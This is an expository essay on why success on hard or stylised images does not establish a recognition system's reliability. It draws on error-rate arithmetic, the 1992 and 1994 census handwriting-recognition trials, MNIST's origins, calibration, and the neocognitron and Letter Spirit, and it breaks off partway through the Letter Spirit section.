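# Does Success on Hard or Stylised Images Show That a Recognition System Is Reliable?

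## What solving a hard image can and cannot imply

A recognition system is a program that assigns a label, an identity or a description to what an image shows. Some read handwritten postcodes, while others match a face to a passport or check a chest scan for pneumonia. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes images for which people have already supplied the right answer, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference between the network's output and that answer. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on test images that were not used in training.

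Those test images usually resemble the training images closely. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) point out in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that researchers have mostly made tests by splitting off a random part of one large collection. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version consists of web photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. A network that correctly identifies 90% of the chairs in ImageNet may do worse on the chairs in somebody's home. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the images a system is trained on and those it is tested or used on. A system is robust to a given shift if the shift doesn't much reduce its accuracy.

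Older systems chose every answer from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which now do much of this work, take an image and a question and answer in ordinary words. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that the newest of these models describe scenes about as well as people do, but one error it records is a Gemini model describing a lamp on a wall as another gun.

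People often praise a recognition system for succeeding on a difficult picture, such as a distorted digit, an ornate letter or an object in a strange position. It is then easy to conclude that the system will also succeed on ordinary pictures and is therefore reliable. The hard-to-easy inference is the step from success on hard images to success on ordinary ones. Reliability here means how rarely a system fails on the images it meets in a stated use, over a stated period or number of images. The use population is the set of images met in that use, with each kind in the proportion in which it occurs.

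### Hard for whom

A hard case is an image that people, models or both often get wrong, and it makes a large difference which.

A picture can be hard for people because the object is difficult to see, such as a household object in dim light, half hidden behind something else. Mayo and colleagues measured this kind of difficulty by showing viewers photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asking them to pick the object from 50 names. They defined an image's difficulty as the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers got it right, and the images that needed longer exposures tended to have poor lighting, obstructions or blur. People also fail because they lack the relevant knowledge. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that one of its networks correctly named a coucal, which most people would recognise only as a bird. The best human labeller in *When does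 dough become a bagel?* (2022) scored 99.0% on ImageNet's objects but 95.4% on its animals and other organisms.

Some photographs that people recognise easily are hard for models. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected clear photographs that an existing network got wrong. Networks of the time labelled photographs of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" or "fox squirrel". The researchers estimated human accuracy on the collection at roughly 90%, while one widely used network scored about 2%.

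An image can also be hard in the sense that similar images are rare in the training data. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions an overturned school bus on a wintry road, which a network labelled "snowplow". Presumably few training photographs show a bus on its side. Rarity depends on the dataset, though. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models that fail on a concept because it never appeared in the paired data used to join their image and language components, even though each component can handle the concept separately.

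An atypical image is unlike most images in its category, as a chair seen from directly above is unlike most pictures of chairs, but it need not be hard to recognise. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people rotated objects with no time limit and two names to choose between, and they chose correctly 98.9% of the time. A stylised image is a drawing, cartoon, ornate letter or other rendering that departs from an ordinary photograph or print. It need not be hard either. Firestone discusses one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which people easily call a cat but many networks labelled "elephant".

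### The argument and its premises

Suppose a system has named 90 out of 100 hard pictures correctly, and someone concludes that it will rarely fail in use. To get there, the argument needs three premises:

1. Whoever chose the cases drew them fairly from the hard ones.
2. Whatever solves hard cases also solves ordinary ones.
3. The bound on error that follows is tight enough for the use.

If a developer tried 1,000 hard pictures and displayed the best 100, the 90% describes those 100 and is weak evidence about hard pictures in general. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how someone picked the cases. The third premise depends on arithmetic and on what the user can tolerate. Most of the argument's appeal comes from the second premise, which is usually a reasonable assumption about people.

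Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, tested how good. They told 224 participants whether somebody had solved one arithmetic problem within 30 seconds, and asked them to predict that person's results on 14 others. The average predictions followed the true frequencies closely, accounting for 74% of their variation. A standard model of test-taking fits the way participants reasoned:

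P(success) = Φ((θ − β) / ε)

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the problem's difficulty, ε is the amount of luck involved, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability. If ε is 1, for example, someone with a 90% chance of solving a hard problem has a skill 1.28 units above its difficulty. On a problem two units easier, the gap is 3.28 and the chance of failure drops to about one in 1,900. In this model, a good record on hard problems implies an excellent one on easy problems, even if the easy ones are never tested.

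But the model gives each problem a single difficulty, the same for everybody, which is the second premise in mathematical form. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use a model of the same family in *Human Learning about AI*. They note that it assumes one ranking of tasks for everyone who attempts them, and that this assumption may fail if different agents excel at different types of task.

Firestone's distinction between performance and competence helps explain why the assumption feels so natural. Performance is what a system does when prompted, and competence is the underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states, that explains what it does. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has performed badly but is still competent in English. When observers see a successful performance, they credit the performer with the competence that would normally lie behind it. With a birdwatcher who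 names a coucal, that competence surely includes telling a bird from a cliff, since hardly anyone learns the first without the second. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* observes that a human driver looking out for pedestrians also draws on everything else the driver knows about streets, whereas a pedestrian detector has only the skill its training gave it. Firestone notes that people and machines can perform alike for different underlying reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made much the same complaint about image-labelling programs in Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He gives the example of a program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby".

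Most of Firestone's article warns against the opposite mistake, inferring from a bizarre failure that a machine lacks a capacity altogether. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both mistakes, since passing or failing one test does not settle whether a system has a capacity. This is a fair way to judge a machine's capacities, but it is less reassuring to users, because a reliability claim is about performance. If a system labels a bus "snowplow" because of some superficial constraint on its output, it may well have the competence to recognise the bus, but the user still has the wrong label.

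People and machines often find different problems hard. In Dreyfuss and Raux's tests on school mathematics, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of problems right against 67% for people, and its successes were unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Yet participants who had to predict its results raised their estimates more after seeing it solve a problem that people find hard than after seeing it solve an easy one. That model is long out of date and the tasks were not images, but recent vision systems show a mismatch too. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), a study of physical reasoning about videos, found a correlation of only 0.38 between what was difficult for models and what was difficult for people. On the clips that people found hardest, people scored 30.7% and the model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%, which is about what guessing would give, so its higher score is not evidence of skill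 on hard cases. *GestaltBench* (2026), which uses still images whose parts a viewer has to join into a whole, reports a best model score of 88% against 71% for people on one family of pictures, and 18% against 89% on another.

People do not always reason from difficulty in this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid money to use the tool. The researchers expected easy errors to put people off more, but the average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The experiment varied failures rather than successes, so it is only indirect evidence about the hard-to-easy inference, but it is some evidence against treating that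 inference as a fixed habit.

### Working the bound

Grant the first premise, and suppose that a fair test has established the error rate on hard images exactly. Leave aside, too, any images on which the system declines to answer. Write h for the share of hard images in the use population, a for the system's error rate on them and b for its error rate on all the others. Then

overall error = h × a + (1 − h) × b

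Suppose hard images make up 1% of use and the system errs on 10% of them. These errors add 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, to the overall error rate. The remaining images add 0.99 × b, where b is the error rate on those images, and results on the hard images give no information about b. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.1%, if b is zero, to 99.1%, if b is 100%.

The top of that range shows how little results on hard images alone limit the overall error, though nobody expects a real system to fail on every ordinary image. The width of the range is always 1 − h, the share of images that the test left out. If half the images in use were hard, the same 10% error rate on them would put the overall error between 5% and 55%.

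Now add a modest form of the second premise, that ordinary images are on average no harder for this system than the hard ones. Then b is at most 10%, and so is the overall error. This one assumption lowers the ceiling from 99.1% to 10%, which still allows 1,000 failures in 10,000 images. Somebody sorting holiday photographs might accept that rate, but a bank reading the amounts on cheques would not. Because the ceiling now equals the error rate on hard images, a user who needs a guarantee of one failure in 1,000 would need the system to achieve that on the hard images themselves. The alternative is to measure b directly and weight the two error rates by the share of each kind of image.

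A small comparison in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) shows how this can happen even when the modest assumption holds. A human annotator and the network GoogLeNet labelled the same 258 photographs, with up to five guesses per photograph.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator right | 219 | 8 |
| Annotator wrong | 24 | 7 |

GoogLeNet correctly labelled 24 of the 31 photographs that this annotator got wrong, which is impressive taken alone. Its error rate was 23% on those photographs and only 3.5% on the ones the annotator found easy. But there were seven times as many easy photographs, so they accounted for 8 of its 15 errors. The sample is tiny and the network old, but the same pattern can occur whenever ordinary images greatly outnumber hard ones.

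### What a hard case might be evidence for

People who point to a solved hard image may have quite different claims in mind, and the claims need different amounts of evidence.

Success on hard images most easily supports the conclusion that a mechanism can work. Some earlier research had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, meaning connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue that feedback might not be necessary, and that researchers should distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. A single network without feedback that solves the task clearly better than chance is enough to refute a claim that feedback is necessary, however often that network would fail in a warehouse or a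 hospital.

Hard images can also help to show that one system beats another, because easy images may leave no difference to compare. On upright objects, four of the five vision-only networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested made no errors and the fifth made one in 51. On rotated objects, the best of the five scored 70.1%, while the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. That difference matters to anyone choosing between them for a job with many odd viewpoints. But such rankings can be fragile. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that details such as the order of the images and how many the model receives at once change accuracy substantially, and that correcting faulty labels raised some scores by up to 10.8%.

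The claim that failures are rare requires the most evidence, because it is about a rate and must specify which images the rate covers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans. People may then credit it with general diagnostic skill, though its success may not carry over to rarer diseases, unusual presentations or a different population of patients. Testing the model on difficult pneumonia scans could show that its method works, or that it outperforms a rival. To estimate how often it will be wrong at a particular hospital, we would also need to know which scans that hospital takes, in what proportions, and how the model does on the routine ones.

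## Stating a reliability claim that can be tested

Nobody can test "this system is reliable" as it stands, because it leaves out which images the system will meet and how many errors would be too many. For a program that reads handwritten digits, a testable version might look like this:

> The system will decline to answer on at most 10% of images of single digits from census forms filled in by the general public. It will mislabel at most 1% of the digits it accepts, and at most 2% of those from any one age group. It will give the same answer at least 999 times in 1,000 when it is shown the same image again.

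The numbers are illustrative, but a tester could now collect some forms and find the claim false. The claim specifies the use population and the groups within it, defines an error, and limits both the rejection rate (the share of images the system declines to answer) and how much repeated answers may vary. Changing any of these can change whether the claim holds. A test the US government ran in 1992 shows how this happens for most of them.

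### The 1992 census test

*The First Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes a trial that the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised after the 1990 census. Bureau staff had been hearing for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. The organisers sent 29 organisations a disc of more than 300,000 handwritten characters for optional training, and later a second disc of about 85,000 unlabelled characters to identify. Twenty-six organisations returned results, from more than 45 systems.

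The test included 58,646 digits written by 500 high-school students. Each image held a single character cut out of its form, so a system couldn't use neighbouring characters as clues. People had already removed the few images they couldn't identify even in context.

About half the systems mislabelled fewer than 5% of the digits. The best, OCRSYS, mislabelled 1.56%, and the runner-up 3.16%. Jon Geist, one of the organisers, labelled the first 10,000 digits by hand and got 1.57% wrong, about the same error rate as OCRSYS.

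### Errors that remain after the system declines

That comparison forces an answer for every image, whereas a system that processes forms can pass doubtful images to a human typist. To do this, it attaches a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1, to each answer. The user picks a threshold and the system rejects every answer at or below it. The error rate then means the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, and it depends on how many answers the system has rejected. In *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, Geist and Wilkinson (1992) write the relation as

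e(r) = (e(0) − f(r)) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rejection rate, e(0) is the error rate when the system answers everything, and f(r) is the number of errors removed by rejection, divided by the total number of images. If every rejected answer is an error, f(r) equals r, and the error rate reaches zero once r equals e(0). If the system rejects answers at random, it removes right and wrong answers in their existing proportions, so the error rate stays at e(0) however many it rejects.

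Geist's own results show how well a reader can reject doubtful digits. He typed a question mark for about 122 of the 10,000 digits and mislabelled about 35. His 1.57% error rate counts all 157 as errors. If the question marks are treated as rejections, he made 35 errors in 9,878 accepted answers, a rate of 0.35%. At the same rejection rate, every machine in the trial had an error rate more than four times as high. Geist and Wilkinson therefore call the match with OCRSYS misleading. They estimate that if Geist had been forced to answer, he would have guessed some of the 122 correctly, and his error rate would probably have been between 0.96% and 1.45%.

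OCRSYS did much worse than Geist at rejection, and worse than most of its rivals. Geist and Wilkinson found that one formula fitted nearly all the systems closely, up to a rejection rate of 15%:

e(r) = ((e₀ − e_min) × exp(−r / r₀) + e_min) / (1 − r)

The constant e₀ is the error rate with no rejection, r₀ controls how quickly rejection removes errors, and e_min represents errors that it hardly touches. For OCRSYS, e_min was 1.34%, so most of its errors were of this stubborn kind. For a system from the German company AEG, which made over twice as many errors when it had to answer everything, e_min was only 0.11%. The fitted curves give these error rates:

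| Share of digits rejected | OCRSYS | AEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

If typists handle the 1,000 digits out of 10,000 that each system classifies with the least confidence, OCRSYS leaves about 135 errors among the other 9,000 and AEG leaves about 61. The AEG system would therefore meet the 1% limit in the claim above, at least on digits like these students', and OCRSYS would not. OCRSYS scores better when no digits are rejected, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have chosen the wrong system for this job, although OCRSYS would have been the better choice for a job with no typists.

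Results after the trial narrowed the gap between people and machines. In *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference*, Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues (1994) report that a technician who worked through all the digits more slowly rejected 3.3% of them and mislabelled 0.28% of the rest. Two more companies also sent in improved machine results. At very low rejection rates, people still made less than half as many errors as the best machine. But one of the new systems read 15.5 characters a second and gave a confidence for each, a task people find slow and uncomfortable. The organisers concluded that people no longer had an economically significant advantage on isolated characters.

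### Calibration

The rejection curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. But some users need the number itself to be right. A doctor who sees "95%" beside a label may act on it without looking at any other scan. A system is calibrated if about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a standard measure of the shortfall. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

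calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 99%, of which 97% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 80%, of which 70% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052, so the system's confidence is off by about five percentage points on average.

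Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful rejection. A system that is right 98.4% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 98.4% has no calibration error, but its confidences don't help find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, by counting how often the success has the higher confidence across all pairs of one success and one failure. If a reliability claim relies on typists to catch doubtful cases, this ability to distinguish them matters more than calibration.

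A user also has to pick the threshold before the real work begins. Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996), in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, recommend that people key two separate samples of the intended work. The user trains the system on one sample and runs it on the other, ranks its answers by confidence, works out the error rate at each rejection rate and chooses a threshold that meets the target error rate. If the same sample is used for both, the threshold can come out too low, because a system usually makes fewer errors on images it has trained on. Both samples must represent the real work, and a very low target requires a large second sample.

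### Census staff and high-school students

The 1992 trial failed that last requirement, and most participants noticed. The training digits, which NIST labelled SD3, came from permanent Census Bureau field workers. The organisers had sent forms to 3,400 of them, and 2,100 returned a completed form. The test digits, TD1, came from maths and science students who filled in the forms as a class exercise. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form.

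Patrick Grother of NIST then tested the two groups against each other. He used a simple system that compares each new digit with stored training examples and picks the label with the most support from the similar ones. Each time, he trained it on 450 writers from one group. To test within a group he used 50 other writers, so that nobody's handwriting appeared on both sides. These were the average error rates, with no rejection:

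| | Tested on staff | Tested on students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on staff | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

In the top row, the same method with the same kind of training made four times as many errors on digits written by students as on digits written by census staff, so neither figure is *the* error rate of the system. Someone who tested it on census staff and reported a 1.7% error rate would be correct, but would still mislead anyone planning to use it on students' digits.

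The system trained on the students' more varied writing did about equally well on both groups (random variation could easily explain the difference between 3.5% and 3.8%). On the staff's neat writing, however, it made twice as many errors as the system trained on staff, as the staff column shows. Its own error rate was no higher on the easy digits than on the hard ones, so the modest assumption that ordinary images are no harder for a system than hard ones held here. But it also had the better score of the two systems on the hard digits, so anyone who used that score to choose a system for neat writing would have chosen the worse one.

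The right choice depends on what share of the digits the system will read were written by students. If that share is s, the staff-trained system errs on 1.7% + 5.1% × s of all digits and the student-trained one on 3.5% + 0.3% × s. The staff-trained system makes fewer errors overall when s is below 37.5%, the point at which the two rates are equal, and the student-trained one makes fewer when s is above it.

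A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. With 10% students and 90% staff, the specialist's overall error rate is 2.2%, but it misreads 6.8% of the students' digits. The example claim therefore sets a separate limit for each age group. Sometimes the cause is a single writing habit. The students crossed their sevens, in the European style, far more often than the staff did. When Kodak added crossed sevens to the training digits and changed nothing else, its system's error rate on the test fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

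Grother was cautious about explaining the difference in digits. NIST had cut out the staff's characters with an older program that often failed where characters touched or overlapped. It produced 9% fewer digits from the same number of forms, so some of the staff's harder digits may have been lost before any system was tested on them. The pattern was also different for capital letters. The staff-trained system erred on 14.2% of staff letters and 19.4% of student letters, and the student-trained system on 19.3% and 16.5%. Each system did better on the group it was trained on, and neither did well on both. Grother thought this weakened the case that the writers themselves explained the difference in digits. These doubts don't change the four error rates for digits, but students' less neat writing may be only part of the reason for them.

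### How the two groups became MNIST

MNIST, one of the most influential test collections in machine learning, comes from these two sets of handwriting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists Burges, Cortes and LeCun as its creators. Christopher Burges had sat on the committee for the census trial. According to MNIST's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, NIST had intended the staff's digits for training and the students' for testing, although the staff's were much cleaner and easier to recognise.

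MNIST's creators mixed the two groups. Anatomies of Intelligence's *MNIST Database Examples* (2019) reproduces their reasoning that conclusions about learning methods should not depend on which part of the data is used for training and which for testing. *EMNIST* (2017), which extends MNIST to letters, reports that NIST's compilers instead advised using the students' digits only for testing, because those digits were more challenging.

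I think both policies make sense for different purposes.

Mixing the two groups of writers allows a fair comparison of learning methods, since each method trains and tests on the same mix. Keeping the groups apart shows how well a system performs on writers unlike those in its training data, which is what a buyer usually needs to know. A single MNIST score averages over both groups, so it can't show a gap like the one between 1.7% and 6.8%.

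When the test images change, the ranking of systems tends to change less than their error rates do. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 and used them to check 25 years of results. The published error rates were slightly off, but the order of the systems remained broadly reliable. Yadav and Bottou also traced each digit to its writer, so researchers can again report results separately for each group of writers.

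### From single digits to real census answers

The organisers of the 1992 trial did not want anybody to buy a system based on its results. Nobody had supervised the participants, and no census office reads isolated characters. Their only advice to buyers was to test any system carefully on images from the intended job. They also warned against assuming that the near-human result on single digits would hold for unconstrained handwriting.

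The second trial, in 1994, supported that warning. Geist and colleagues used answers about industry and occupation from real 1990 census forms, where respondents had written words and phrases in one open box. Twenty-five organisations signed up and ten returned results. On 9,000 answers scanned from paper, the best system submitted on time got 39.7% wrong, compared with 8.5% for the typists who had worked on the census. The same system got 50.0% wrong on poorer images from microfilm. Wilson and colleagues later compared the organisations that had entered both trials and found no correlation between their error rates on single characters and their error rates on whole answers. Splitting a line of writing into characters had become the hardest part of the task, and the first trial had supplied characters that were already separated.

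The new task also made it less obvious what counted as an error. The figures above count an answer as wrong if even one character is wrong. If somebody wrote "drives the truck", this measure treats "drives the trucks" and "carries bags" as equally wrong, although a clerk would assign only the first to the correct occupation. The organisers therefore also counted the characters that a system had inserted, left out or replaced. By that measure, the best system's error rate was 18.7% and the typists' was 1.6%. The Bureau needed the right occupation code, which neither measure scores, and Wilson and colleagues suggest scoring it directly.

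When the best system rejected half the answers, its error rate on the rest fell to 6.3%. The organisers also simulated using the machine's answers for the 40% it was most confident about and the typists' entries for the rest. This combination got 8.3% of answers wrong, compared with 8.6% for the typists alone. So a system that failed on two answers in five could still have taken over a good part of the work without raising the overall error rate. But the combination got 96 answers wrong that the typists had right, and 116 right that the typists had wrong. If the 96 had come mostly from one occupation, the census might have been worse off despite the lower total.

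Cleaning the test images can change a result just as much. Wilson and colleagues describe a comparison of two commercial systems on forms from 700 people. On a cleaned set of digits, with the problematic images removed, the newer system cut the error rate by a factor of up to eight. On the full set, which included stray marks and badly aligned forms, its advantage was much smaller, and at a rejection rate of 4% it made 81% as many errors as the older system. The cleaned set was better for comparing how the two systems recognise digits, but a buyer whose forms have stray marks and poor alignment would learn more from the full set.

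### Separate measures for separate failures

The census trials scored one answer per image. That is enough for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a vision-language model's answers can vary between attempts. Suppose one model errs at random on 10% of its attempts at every image, and another always errs on the same 10% of images. A test with one attempt per image would measure an error rate of about 10% for both. If the user asks three times and takes the majority answer, the first model will give two or more wrong answers 2.8% of the time, while the second will still be wrong on the same 10% of images.

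Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of variation in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They run each task five times and compute

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five scores only 0.36. The measure deliberately ignores whether the agent is any good, so a user has to read it alongside accuracy.

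They divide reliability into consistency and three other parts, with twelve measures in all. Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy. Predictability covers calibration and the separation of successes from failures. Safety covers how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results. In their tests of 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency remained low. On one of the two sets of tasks, the newest models were no better than older ones at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes. The measures mostly apply to the systems discussed here, but the scores don't, because the tests did not cover image recognition.

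Some reliability measures need care when applied to recognition systems. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. Grother's staff-trained system was 98.3% accurate on staff and 93.2% on students. Its error rate quadrupled, from 1.7% to 6.8%, but its robustness score is 0.95, which makes the loss look small. When accuracy is already high, a ratio of error rates is more informative to someone who has to deal with the errors.

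Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. Error rates for digit recognition have the same problem. Misreading the last digit of a cheque for $9,000 costs a few dollars at most, while misreading the first can cost thousands, yet an error rate counts both mistakes equally. A bank would do better to set a separate and much stricter limit for errors in the first digit.

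## Examples chosen by a system's builders

The organisers of the 1992 census trial chose the test digits and sent them out without labels, so no company could pick the digits it was scored on. In most demonstrations, by contrast, the system's builders choose the pictures, run the system on them and publish the results. This is not dishonest, since a new idea needs illustrating, but pictures chosen this way show what a system can do and give little evidence of how often it does it.

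### How to read a demonstration

Suppose a builder prints 30 pictures, all of which the system labelled correctly. If the builder drew those 30 at random and tried no others, the system is probably quite good. A system that gets a tenth of such pictures wrong would label all 30 correctly only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). But if the builder tried 60 pictures and printed the 30 that worked, the system was right only half the time. The printed page looks the same either way, so a reader needs to know how many pictures the builder tried.

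It also matters who picked the examples. Builders know which distortions their design can handle, and those are the ones they think of first. If they designed a system to cope with off-centre digits, they will test it on off-centre digits, and the result can make the system look more reliable than it is, even if nobody hid a failure.

A demonstration is much more useful when it includes failures, because readers can look at what the failures have in common and check whether any are pictures that a person would find easy.

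Tuning is harder to spot. Most systems have settings that somebody chooses by trial and error. Suppose a builder tries 20 settings on the same ten pictures, and the system would get 70% of new pictures right with any of those settings. The chance that a given setting gets all ten right is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰, or about 44%. The 44% assumes that the settings' results are independent, and it would be lower if similar settings succeeded on the same pictures, as they tend to. The builder could then truthfully report a perfect score for a system that will fail on 30% of new pictures. The usual remedy is a blind test set, which the builder doesn't use until the settings are fixed.

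### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted a neural network that could recognise a shape wherever it appeared and however it was bent. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes one that takes an image of 16 by 16 points and passes it through three stages, each with two layers of cells. Each cell in the first layer, called an S-cell, responds to one small feature in one place, such as the peak of an "A". Each cell in the second layer, called a C-cell, responds if any of a cluster of neighbouring S-cells detects that feature, so the feature can move a little without changing the C-cell's response. The next stage combines the C-cells' responses into larger features.

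In *Neocognitron*, a later encyclopedia article, Fukushima (2007) explains why the network needs several stages. If a single stage tolerated large shifts in the parts of an "A", it would also accept a jumble of the same parts. Each stage therefore tolerates only small shifts, and these add up across the stages, so the network can tolerate quite heavy deformation.

How closely must a feature match before an S-cell responds? Fukushima's 1980 equations imply a simple rule for a cell that has learned one feature. If s is the similarity between that feature and the new input, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, the cell responds only when

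s > r / (1 + r)

where r is a number that the builder sets for each stage. Fukushima set r to 4 in the first stage and 1.5 in the other two, so the thresholds were 0.8 and 0.6. A higher r helps the network tell similar digits apart but makes it less tolerant of deformation. Fukushima describes the choice as a compromise between the two, and the best compromise depends on which digits the network has to read.

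He trained the network on just five patterns, one example each of the digits 0 to 4, and presented each of them 20 times in varying positions. The results figure shows seven versions of each digit. The first is the training pattern, the next two are in different positions, three have a changed shape or size, and the last is incomplete or noisy. The network recognised all 35. But five of these were the training patterns, and ten more differed from them only in position, which had also varied during training. The other 20 had kinds of change that did not occur in training.

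Fukushima calls the images "some examples" of distorted patterns that the network recognised correctly. He doesn't report how many he tried or an error rate. These omissions were reasonable for his main purpose, which was to propose a mechanism that might resemble the brain's. But he also predicted that the same design would greatly improve practical pattern recognisers, and 20 images of five digits are weak evidence for that.

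The rest of the 1980 paper is more informative about reliability than the famous figure. Fukushima's network learned to tell apart four letters of similar shape, X, Y, T and Z. He then tried all ten digits. The network could learn them if he adjusted the settings properly and presented the patterns skilfully, but a small change in either made a critical difference. He suspected that the network had too few cells for ten digits, and his computer didn't have enough memory to try more.

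*Improving the Performance of the Neocognitron* (Lovell, Simon and Tsoi, 1993) reports that results were similarly sensitive to settings whose values the published work seldom gave. This makes a demonstration hard to check, because someone who gets worse results with other settings can't tell whether the design or the settings caused them.

Two years later, Lovell, Downs and Tsoi (1995) evaluated Fukushima's design more fully in *Is the Neocognitron Capable of State-of-the-Art Digit Recognition?*. They tested it on handwritten digits and tried to improve it. They developed two methods of adjusting the selectivity settings, the r values above, but even with the better method, the network seemed not to use the features that distinguish one digit from another. They then replaced its last layer with a more conventional neural network. Neither the original nor the new versions performed as well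 as existing digit readers. Lovell and colleagues blamed the reliance on a person to choose the selectivity settings and the training data. They said this verdict applied only to Fukushima's implementation, not to the idea of building up features in stages.

Fukushima's group also moved on to large collections of real handwriting. *Training neocognitron to recognize handwritten digits in the real world* (Fukushima, Nagahara and Shouno, 1997) reported more than 97% correct on ETL-1, a Japanese database. A 2001 version was trained on 3,000 digits. It correctly recognised all of those and 98.5% of a blind test set of another 3,000. Its error rate on the blind set was close to that of the best system in the 1992 census trial, though that trial used different digits.

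This is a good reply to anyone who thought the design could never read digits well, but a weaker defence of the inference from the 1980 figure, because the later networks were different. The 2001 version had an extra layer for detecting contrast and a new training method, and it learned from 300 examples of each digit instead of one. Its two scores also show why the choice of examples matters. A builder who picked 50 images from the training set could have printed 50 successes without trying to avoid failures, even though the network made about 45 errors on the blind set.

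Convolutional networks, which became the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, use the same underlying idea: they detect local features and tolerate small shifts over many layers. Someone who concluded from Fukushima's deformed numerals in 1980 that the approach was promising would have been right, but the program itself would not have read postcodes well enough for practical use.

### Letter Spirit

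Fukushima at least hoped his network would be useful in practical machines. The builders of Letter Spirit, a program for reading and designing ornate alphabets, had a different aim.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had long been interested in how people recognise an "a" in typefaces that share almost no shapes. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985) he argued that a program would need full-scale intelligence to handle letters as flexibly as people do. On this view, an eccentric "a" is a central problem for AI because it tests whether a program has the abstract concept of the letter or only a stock of familiar shapes. In *Letter Spirit*, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) accordingly describe the project as a model of human perception and creativity. In *Letter Spirit (part one)*, McGraw (1995) says the group wanted more than an engineering solution to typeface design.

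Every letter in Letter Spirit is made of short straight lines on a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down. Each of the 56 possible lines is either on or off. The grid removes curves, line thickness and other fine detail, so a designer who wants a new style has to change the basic structure of the letter. McGraw and Drasin explain in *Recognition of Gridletters* that many of the resulting alphabets, called gridfonts, are spiky, sparse or otherwise bizarre.

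#### Three simple recognisers

McGraw and Drasin built three programs that read gridletters, to compare with the more elaborate recogniser the project planned to use. DumRec compares a new letter with stored ones and measures how far their features agree, weighting some features more than others. NetRec is a small neural network with one input for each of the 56 possible lines. FnetRec adds smaller networks to NetRec, each trained to detect a feature such as the letter's height or the number of loose ends. In a summary of their paper, Prasangsit (1999) reports that DumRec scored 74.3% on letters it hadn't been trained on, FnetRec 72.84% and NetRec 70.45%.

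DumRec came first overall, yet it got none of the test set's "o"s right and did not consistently confuse them with any one letter. McGraw and Drasin thought the likely cause was a badly chosen weight for closed shapes. The two networks did poorly on "h", which they usually classified as "b" or "k".

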